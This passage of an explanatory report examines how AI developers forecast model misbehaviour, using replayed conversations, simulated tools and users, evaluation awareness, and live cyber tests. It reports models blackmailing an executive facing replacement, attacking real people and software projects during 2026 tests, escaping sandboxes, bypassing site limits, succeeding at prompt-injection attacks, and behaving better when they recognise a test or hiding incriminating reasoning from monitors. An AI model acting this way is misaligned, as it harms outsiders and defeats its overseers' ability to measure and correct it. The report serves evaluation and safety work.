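The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the researchers say, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore have accounted for a factor of at least eight. The team thinks the most likely cause is that it generated the replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, which it has since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search or a file may return something different on the day of the replay.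 A forecast may also be accurate only because the two ratios offset each other.

This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a replay environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask next year. But the finding comes from releases a few months apart, and the effect of using old conversations could be much larger after a bigger change in what a model can do.

While a single model was in service, the failure rate in a typical category varied more from week to week than it changed between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its system prompts during those weeks. The team had drawn conversations from a long period and suspects that the most recent ones would have worked better.

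A developer can also measure the environment's error before release, by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model, whose real rates are known. That suggests a correction much like the rectifier, but with a ratio instead of a difference:

corrected forecast = old real rate × (new simulated rate / old simulated rate)

For harassment, the simulated rate fell from 37.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 36.5 with GPT-5.4. Scaling GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 by the same ratio gives a corrected forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, whose real rate was 63.4. That is much closer than the uncorrected 36.5. For sexual content, the correction makes the forecast worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the real rate was 110. The correction works only if the simulated environment distorts both models' behaviour by the same factor.

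### The rarest failure a replay can find

OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, it would take about 600,000 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing one case at that rate. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A million replays would have about a 10% chance of including such a failure.

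They propose replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the skew, as in importance sampling. They haven't tried it yet. Suppose a failure happens once in a million replies, and 90% of failures come from an identifiable 1% of conversations. A million random replays would contain one failure on average. If half the replays came from the risky 1%, that half would contain about 45 failures, each given a weight of 0.02.

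The developer can measure how common risky conversations are in its own logs, so the weights would be reliable. Under-coverage would still be a danger if the classifier that picks risky conversations missed most of the failures. Skewed sampling also can't reveal a failure that no old conversation would trigger.

### Replays without private data

Outside evaluators can't see ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of the conversations with each of the three later models.

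Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes WildChat useful for estimating roughly which failures are common, but weak for choosing between two similar models.

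Outsiders usually can't read a model's raw reasoning either, and the graders use it to judge dishonesty. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains little such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Even so, the replays reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate.

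Public conversations also let researchers compare different companies' models on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that audits models in invented scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

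Petri is meant to expose severe misbehaviour, so its close agreement with results from everyday chat is surprising. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a general tendency that extends to severe cases, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. They don't know which is right. They also had no real failure rates from the other laboratories, so this part of the work only checks one test against another.

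### What a developer could decide with the forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes the use of these forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's new flagship model. OpenAI used both Sol and GPT-5.5 to replay GPT-5.5's past conversations, then compared the results so that errors common to both replays would cancel. From the replays, OpenAI predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from about 50 to 70 cases per 100,000 replies, and a fall of roughly 40% in bad responses on mental health. It judged that the rise didn't materially change the model's overall risk, because the rate was still low, and released the model.

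That reasoning seems reasonable for a small rise in a moderate harm, but the statistics behind it were loose. OpenAI used a 10% significance level for each comparison and didn't adjust for making several, so about one comparison in ten would have looked significant even if nothing had changed.

Occasional very large errors matter more for release decisions than typical ones. As OpenAI points out, if a method sometimes goes badly wrong, a large predicted increase may be an artefact. False reassurance is worse: if the company had set a limit of 20 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, the forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been well below the limit, but the model would have exceeded it. A forecast therefore supports a release most strongly when the predicted rate is far below the level that would cause concern and the same simulation has recently reproduced the old model's real rate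 for that behaviour.

OpenAI now measures the second condition. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. Those behaviours need further testing by other means before release, because replay may overestimate or underestimate how often they occur.

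OpenAI has found it harder to keep checking its forecasts after release. It also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed its simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare them with the real rates. It says it will make this comparison a priority for future models. One way to do so would be to keep running the old graders and settings alongside the new ones for a few weeks after each release, so that improvements to the simulation don't prevent OpenAI from checking whether its forecasts were accurate.

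Forecasts of how the models behave as coding agents for OpenAI's own staff have been checked less precisely. Replays predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of its use inside the company then found increases of similar size.

By September, the same kind of replay favoured the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received 34 serious flags on 54,218 past coding tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The difference is too large to be chance, but the grader relies on the model's written reasoning, and the card also reports that Astra is less likely to write down incriminating thoughts. The grader could therefore be missing some of Astra's misbehaviour. Running it on real use wouldn't show whether this is so, because it would miss the same cases there.

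Old conversations are also a poor guide to things that only the new model can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for long-running tasks. The model behaved badly in ways the existing pre-release evaluations hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations.

Forecasts can also show how much live traffic to check in the first days after a release, and which failures to look for. Suppose OpenAI had graded the first 10,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 for calculator hacking. The chance of finding two or more cases would have been about 1% if the forecast had been right, but at the real rate it was about 87%. A sample one-seventieth the size of the study's would therefore probably have revealed its worst forecasting error.

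## Simulated tools, and models that recognise a test

To replay a chat, an evaluator mostly needs the user's old messages. An agent also needs something to answer its commands. If the agent tries to delete a folder or send a payment, the evaluator has to either let the action happen or make up the result. A *tool simulator* is a program, often another language model, that makes up the result by writing the reply a real tool would have given.

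Simulation can go wrong if the simulated world doesn't work like the real one, or if the agent recognises that it is in a test and behaves differently.

### A language model that plays the tools

ToolEmu, published in 2023, pioneered the use of a language model to simulate an agent's tools. GPT-4 simulated 311 tools from 36 toolkits in 144 test cases, so nobody had to build a working bank or mail server. A test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases.

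People then reviewed the reported failures and judged 68.8% of them to be real-world risks. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, call the other 31.2% a false positive rate, though it is more exactly the share of reported failures that weren't real. If 68.8% of the safest agent's reported failures were also real, about 16% of its runs would contain a confirmed failure.

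The true rate could still be higher than 23.9%, because reviewing reported failures can't reveal the ones the simulator masked. Suppose an agent issues a careless delete command and the simulator replies with an invented error message. The agent looks safe, although the real tool would have deleted the files. People would also have to check a sample of the runs that passed to find such cases.

This result is good for finding failures, because about two in three leads are genuine and each takes 15 minutes. It is a much weaker basis for estimating a failure rate.

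### From recorded logs to live systems

Li and colleagues sorted 40 benchmarks of agent safety by how realistic their surroundings are.

| Environment | What answers the agent | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded logs | Nothing, since a model only judges a finished transcript | 0 |
| Emulated | A language model that invents each reply | 1 |
| Sandboxed | Isolated tools, often written for the test | 34 |
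| Containerised | Real software in a sealed-off copy of a computer | 4 |
| Live | Real websites and services | 1 |

Li and colleagues count benchmarks built on recorded logs separately because these test whether a model can recognise a risk, not how it acts.

They conclude that tests in more faithful environments consistently find more unsafe behaviour. If so, the 34 sandboxed benchmarks make agents look safer than they are. Their main example compares ToolEmu's 23.9% with results from OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents a real command line, browser and messaging tools inside containers. Harmless requests in OpenAgentSafety led to unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of the tasks that offered an opportunity for it.

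These two figures aren't comparable enough to support the conclusion. ToolEmu's figure is for its safest agent, while OpenAgentSafety's is a range that counts only tasks where something could go wrong. The benchmarks also use different tasks, agents and scoring methods. At least one sandboxed benchmark reports rates of unsafe behaviour that are just as high. In Agent-SafetyBench, agents behaved safely only 30.4% of the time on average.

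Li and colleagues made a closer comparison in their own experiments, running the same 12 models on two tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Every model did worse in the containerised test, AgentDojo, than in the sandboxed one, InjecAgent. No attack succeeded against ten of the models in InjecAgent, but in AgentDojo the success rate against each of those ten was between 50% and 100%.

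Comparing the same models in both tests rules out differences between models as an explanation for the gap, but the attacks still differ. The gap is also suspiciously large. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 50 attacks in one test and none of the 250 in the other, which might be due more to the choice of attacks or the way each test scores success than to the containers.

Real tools could plausibly expose more failures because richer tools give an agent more ways to carry out an attacker's instructions. An agent that can't work out how to carry them out will look safe, which WASP, the one live benchmark, calls "security by incompetence". But a simulator can also show too many failures, as ToolEmu did when it reported ones that people rejected.

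Settling the question would take a paired test, with the same agents doing the same tasks at two levels of realism. RAS-Eval, another benchmark in the review, would suit this test because its tools can run either in simulation or for real.

### Right reply, wrong world

A tool simulator must write a believable reply and keep track of what the action changed. For example, after a simulated transfer of $100, both account balances should be different the next time the agent checks them.

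In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They took 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments and ran the actual code to get the correct answers. They then asked seven language models to predict each call's reply and every change to the stored data. They gave each model the tool's source code and the complete data from before the call, which is more than many tool simulators have.

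The models almost always got the data right when an action changed nothing, but they were right in only 10% to 23% of cases when it changed something. Their accuracy was 36% to 72% for one change and at most 4% for five.

The models' overall scores, from 32.5% to 42.3%, depend heavily on the mix of cases. Three-quarters of the benchmark's calls change state. If 90% of an agent's calls were reads and only 10% changed state, the best of these models would get about 92% of them right. But in a run with five state-changing calls, a simulator that gets each one right 23% of the time would get the whole run right less than once in 1,000 runs, assuming independent errors.

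The agent would not see many of these errors. Liu and colleagues found that when four of the models failed to predict the result of a call that made at least three changes, they still got the written reply exactly right in 50% to 64% of cases. In those cases, an evaluator who judges safety by the final state of the data would be grading an incorrect result, even though the transcript looks fine.

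Under the strict scoring, a prediction failed if any stored value was wrong, including timestamps that nobody could know without running the code. The models also answered with extended reasoning turned off, and some of their errors would never affect an agent. Still, the pattern suggests using a language model to answer calls that only read data and real code to carry out calls that change it.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small model for the job. It got 45.3% of cases right, compared with 42.3% for the best general model. That is a difference of 12 cases in 400, which could easily be chance.

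### Spending real calls on a better simulator

Commercial services don't hand out their source code. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, got round this by studying how the real tools respond. They set up test accounts on applications such as Slack and Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar service, and then built each simulator in three stages:

1. People wrote valid calls to each tool, and the researchers recorded the real replies.
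2. A language model altered those calls to make them fail, for example by leaving out a required field or combining settings that contradict each other. The researchers ran these on the real service too.
3. A language model read the recorded calls and replies and wrote an ordinary program that imitates the tool, with a store of data that persists between calls.

They compared the programs for Lark with 50 recorded calls to the real service, half of which had succeeded. In 94% of cases, the programs matched the real service on whether a call should succeed. Simulators built from the documentation alone matched it in 58%, little better than chance. These simulators rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, apparently because the language model had added rules that the real service doesn't have.

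With only 50 calls, the 95% confidence interval for the better method runs from about 84% to 98%. The test also covered only one application. Because the researchers reconstructed the starting data for every call, it doesn't show how errors build up over a long task. The 94% isn't comparable to the EnvSimBench scores, because agreeing that a call succeeds is much easier than predicting every change it makes.

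The method also suggests using some of the real tests to learn how the tools behave. For example, sending a malformed calendar request from a test account is easy and harmless, and the evaluator can use the result to improve every later simulation. The evaluator can then save the dangerous or expensive real tests for the agent itself.

### Four aids for a coding agent's simulator

OpenAI faced a harder version of this problem with its internal coding agents, whose tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls. Rebuilding everything those calls touched is often impossible. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 play the tools, with four aids:

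- **The original run.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. It can also reproduce temporary faults, such as a service that was down. This matters because unexpected tool failures often provoke misbehaviour.
- **The matching codebase.** The simulator has a copy of the code as it stood at the time, including unsaved work in progress, and can run commands in it that don't need outside access.
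- **Past tool responses.** A searchable database of calls and replies from other conversations shows what each tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only network access.** The simulator can look up what an outside service would have returned, but can't change anything there.

To test the result, the researchers took about 120,000 tasks on which OpenAI's staff had used GPT-5.4 and had the newer GPT-5.5 redo the final stage with simulated tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real and simulated versions in random order and had to pick the real one. When the tools were simulated without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

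The researchers had spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator and the judge, so the judge wasn't deliberately weak. Its success against the unaided simulator also shows that it could detect a poor imitation.

### What passing for real leaves open

A simulated run can be believable and still be wrong. Suppose an agent tries to delete a shared database. The real system might block the deletion because the agent lacks permission, while the simulator reports that it succeeded. Both transcripts would look natural, but only the simulated one would show a disaster. EnvSimBench shows how easily a simulator's reply can differ from the underlying state.

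An average of 50% can also hide large errors. A judge that always spotted fake web searches, but always preferred simulated file edits to real ones, would score 50% too. A different judge might notice clues that GPT-5.4 misses, especially since GPT-5.4 also wrote the simulated replies.

The most important limit, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge, is that the original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. A new kind of misbehaviour would be such a path. The simulator is therefore likely to be least reliable in the few runs that matter most to an evaluator, which are too rare to affect the average.

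Evaluators can get better evidence by comparing failure rates in simulation with those in real use, since these rates are what matter. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with the same model and simulated tools, and found rates of misaligned behaviour "just about, within error bars" of those in real use. But replaying a model's own tasks is the easiest case, because the new run will often follow the old one closely. Comparing GPT-5.5's simulated rates with its real ones would be more convincing.

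### Simulating only the dangerous part

Sometimes an evaluator can keep most of the test environment real. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the web by adding one invented, unreliable page to real search results. The page was added only to the results sent to the agent, so it could not mislead ordinary users, as it might have on the live web.

In the worst case, an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe response in 90.5% of tests. The failure rate in ordinary use can't be read from this figure, because every test included a bad page and the researchers kept only test cases that had already misled a baseline agent. They also sampled 8,933 highly ranked search results and found that 4.3% came from content farms or similar sites. Few of those pages would be as dangerous as the ones invented for the tests. To turn the 90.5% into a real failure rate,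 an evaluator would again need the importance weight, which here depends on how often agents meet pages like those in the tests.

### Users who are too easy to please

Many agent tests also simulate the person giving the instructions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with 451 people. Both groups dealt with the same customer-service agent on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test in which customers change flights or return goods.

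The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, while people were more likely to push back. This made the tasks easier, and the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. The researchers combined six measures to score how closely each of 31 simulators resembled a human user. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

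Much of that difference is in manner, which doesn't always change the outcome. Zhou and colleagues also compared success rates among tasks of similar difficulty. With GPT-4o as the user, success rates differed from the human results by an average of 9.6 percentage points, but one group of people differed from another by 8.1. GPT-4o would therefore be a reasonable stand-in for estimating how often this agent succeeds, but a poor one for studying how it handles an angry customer. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users, and four models trained specially for that kind of role scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

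The humans in this study were paid volunteers acting out a written role with none of their own money at stake, so real customers may be even harder.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, so a fair comparison of two agents requires the same simulated user for both. Simulated users also made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

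The simulators were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. To learn how well an agent serves each group, an evaluator therefore needs some paired tests with people from that group.

### Why recognising a test biases the answer

All the errors so far come from the simulated world, but the model under test creates another gap through *evaluation awareness*, which is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that someone is testing it.

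Ordinary simulator errors can push a failure rate up or down, and some of them cancel. Evaluation awareness is more likely to push it one way. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking, every test it recognises makes it look safer. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, f₁ its failure rate in those runs, and f₀ its failure rate when it believes the situation is real. The measured rate is

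(1 − a) × f₀ + a × f₁

Suppose a model fails at rate f₀ when it believes the situation is real and at rate f₁ when it suspects a test, and it recognises a fraction a of tests. If it almost never suspects a test in actual use, its true failure rate is roughly f₀, and the measured rate differs from that by a × (f₁ − f₀). If f₀ is 10%, f₁ is 1% and a is 90%, the evaluator will measure 1.9%, about a fifth of the true rate.

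Two methods that help with other simulator errors don't help much when the model recognises a test. Paired tests leave the bias in place if staff stage the real half of each pair and the model recognises that too. Importance sampling may even make the problem worse, because dangerous scenarios are likely to look more like tests than everyday requests do.

The bias can make a model look safer or less safe, depending on what the model thinks the test is about. A model that believes its tools are fake might act recklessly because nobody can be hurt, and one that is thinking about how to satisfy a grader might cheat more.

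### How easily models can tell

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. In the first, a separate copy of the model read a complete transcript and classified it as real use or a test. For the other two, they searched the model's written reasoning, once for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and once for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading it.

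| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics problems) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

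On every standard test, including two private ones, the copy recognised 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were often from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The replayed conversations passed for real because nearly everything in them was real. They even looked slightly less like tests than the genuine conversations did, by a margin larger than chance would usually produce in samples of more than 200,000.

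A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while doing the task. The copy that read the SWE-Bench transcripts classed all of them as tests, but the model that did the work never wrote that it was undergoing an alignment test. It may not have considered the question, or it may have noticed without writing it down. The 26.8% for scheming tests comes largely from one set, about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the figure was 43.7%. In most of the other scheming tests it was below 5%.

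These replays were of chat, so they don't show that an agent would find simulated tools equally convincing. A tool simulator's mistakes, such as a missing file or a balance that doesn't add up, could change what happens in the test and also reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, and for many tests of ability it probably does. Knowing that a mathematics problem comes from an exam doesn't help anyone solve it, and a model that already does its best has nothing to change.

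The evidence is different for harmful behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an email assistant at an invented company. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers asked it to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test.

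That is a large difference, but it doesn't prove that the belief caused the restraint, because the model sorted the runs itself. Some unrelated variation in its reasoning may have made it both more cautious and more inclined to mention a test, or it may have already decided against blackmail and then offered the test as a reason. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), who developed the scheming tests used in OpenAI's comparison, did find causal evidence that awareness of a test makes models less likely to break rules covertly, and that unawareness makes them more likely to.

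Williams and colleagues provide newer but less direct evidence. An automated monitor read GPT-5.2's reasoning and actions and rated how much metagaming had affected its decisions, from 0 to 100. The average was 72.7 in the tests for cheating, 50.5 in the scheming tests and 9.5 in SWE-Bench, compared with 0.08 in real conversations.

These averages include runs with no metagaming. If those runs scored zero, the average among the rest was about 82 for scheming, 96 for cheating and 33 for SWE-Bench. So GPT-5.2's thinking about its graders seems to have mattered a great deal in tests of its conduct and much less in tests of its coding. That fits the objection's strongest case, which is about ability, and counts against extending the objection to safety.

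Like OpenAI's graders, the monitor depended on what the model wrote down. Its scores also don't show whether metagaming made the model behave better or worse.

An evaluator can examine this directly by running each scenario twice in the same simulator, once as written and once with the clues that a detector picked up removed. If the failure rate rises in the second version, the first probably understated how often the model fails. If the rate stays the same, the edit may not have removed all the clues, so the evaluator should run the detector again before concluding that awareness made no difference.

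## Testing agents on live systems after the incidents of 2026

The most direct way to learn how an agent behaves when its actions have real effects is to test it on live systems. In the summer of 2026, agents under test attacked real people and companies, and two of the main organisations that run such tests paused some of their work.

### The July test at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what frontier models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. In July 2026 it was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

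AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations, in ten of the 122 runs. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such action in 44 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a real maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

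AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and have the same resources as a human attacker. A local copy of the tools might have served the first purpose, but not the second. The instructions didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the attacks, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

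The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. The evaluation had no real-time monitoring, and AISI found out only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. In each case, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had left it connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that fifteen outside systems installed. It then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

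To find out how often this had happened, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, but missed one of the four incidents. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

In October, Anthropic disclosed a wider problem in which Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, both in tests and in internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* says that US government agencies run some of the sites. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case covered by Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting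 it "unacceptable".

The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption in the EU's AI Act exempts live testing of this kind.

### What has resumed

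AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI said it could resume most evaluation activity. It had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring, and changed how it designs tests. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

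Anthropic paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that both had resumed by 31 August, with no internet access by default. The October suspension covered every internal evaluation, not just cyber tests.

### Can simulation replace live tests?

AISI has already moved one risky test entirely into simulation. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attack outsiders during a cyber exercise. It used Petri, the auditing tool also used in the comparison with public chats, to simulate the whole scenario with language models, so the test exposed no one to an attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked simulated outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did.

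Simulation also lets evaluators repeat an event that happened only once. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an internal research model broke into outside systems, then stopped when it realised they were real. But when Anthropic restarted it from points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

The main argument for live tests is that simulation missed the problem. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed failures this severe. The company had never run a cyber exercise that could not be solved within its limits and that contained signs of both simulation and reality. The misconfigured tests created that combination by accident.

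Once Anthropic knew what to build, however, it could reproduce the failure in simulation. In a replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Evaluators had needed the live incident to learn which scenario was missing.

The 30% figure is hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might not have taken them on a real system. But Mythos 5 had also written that it was in a simulation while it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model stopped attacking only if the evidence was unambiguous.

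AISI's replays support the same conclusion. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model back into simulated copies of the July test. It often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test didn't lower the attack rate (AISI, 2026). Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

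That advice is well supported for Mythos 5, which attacked both in simulation and on live systems. It is less certain for the newer Claude models, which have no comparable live result. They attacked less in AISI's replays, but also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. More runs in the same simulator can't easily settle that question, which is a good reason to keep a few live tests.

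### Widening access in stages

An evaluator can make tests more realistic in stages, so that few agents reach a live system, and only after passing cheaper tests. The four stages below combine practices that AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have published separately. The conditions for moving to the next stage are suggestions, not an agreed standard.

| Stage | What the agent can change | Evidence needed before the next stage |
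|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | Nothing outside the simulator | No attacks on outsiders in thousands of varied runs, some with unsolvable tasks |
| Isolated copies of real services | Copies that the evaluator can reset | Results close to the simulated ones, and a boundary that holds when the agent tries to break it |
| Read-only live access | Nothing, if the network controls work | No attempts to go beyond reading, and a monitor that catches planted violations |
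| Supervised live action | Test accounts, and dealings with people who have agreed to take part | Live results close to the simulated ones, before any wider use |

The number of clean runs (those without an attack) needed with simulated tools depends on how many live tests will follow. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean runs give a 95% confidence upper bound of 0.1% on the simulated attack rate. If the live rate equalled that bound, 200 live tests would have an 18% chance of at least one attack. With 30,000 clean runs, the bound would be 0.01% and the chance about 2%.

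The runs also need to cover varied scenarios, because a good result in one is weak evidence about another. In August, Anthropic reported that its production models had behaved much better in simulated cyber incidents than a model it had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. The 80% figure for Mythos 5 came from Anthropic's later replica, which used a different scenario.

**Isolated copies.** At this stage the agent uses real software on a sealed network, which avoids the errors language models make when they must track what each action changed. Anthropic asks its testing partners to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is offline and to check that the task has a solution. It also wants them to have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. This precaution is sensible, since OpenAI has disclosed that its models escaped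 a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw.

Anthropic also advises partners to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). In the incidents it reported in July, the claim was false, which may have made the models doubt whether the systems they saw were real.

Some tests need current web pages or the real state of a service, which read-only live access can provide. OpenAI's tool simulator for coding agents already had such access. The network should enforce the read-only limit, because the test is partly about whether the agent obeys instructions. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access in each case instead of granting it by default.

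The evaluator also needs to know that the monitor works. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents, the new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. The planted violations should therefore include some in which the agent gives a convincing but false excuse.

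The last stage is supervised live action, in which the agent acts through accounts that the evaluator owns and a person approves anything that would be hard to undo. A blocked attempt still counts as a failure, so the evaluator can measure harmful behaviour without letting it succeed. Anthropic sets a similar condition for internet access in tests of unreleased models, asking whether the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

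Supervision can also affect the result, because having to wait for approval reveals to an agent that someone is watching. Evaluators can reduce this effect by letting reversible actions go ahead without a visible pause.

All of this is voluntary. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't trying to impose requirements on developers, though it hopes agreed practices could later inform formal standards.

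### Dividing a budget for live tests

Suppose an agent has reached the last stage and the evaluator has 590 units of money to spend. Routine tasks make up 80% of the agent's use, changes to shared files 15%, and payments 5%. The evaluator has already run many simulations of each kind of task, and will pair every live test with a simulated one to correct the simulated average.

The important quantity now is how much the gap between real and simulated results varies from task to task. Suppose the gap's standard deviation is 0.1 for routine tasks, 0.3 for shared files and 0.5 for payments. If results are pass-or-fail and the simulator is wrong equally often in each direction, it is wrong in about 1%, 9% and 25% of these tasks, respectively.

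The earlier cost rule sets the number of tests in proportion to share × standard deviation / √cost. Multiplying each result by 2,000 gives numbers of tests that use exactly the budget.

| Kind of task | Share of use | Standard deviation of the gap | Cost per live test | Share × standard deviation / √cost | Live tests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.08 | 160 | 160 |
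| Shared files | 15% | 0.3 | 4 | 0.0225 | 45 | 180 |
| Payments | 5% | 0.5 | 25 | 0.005 | 10 | 250 |

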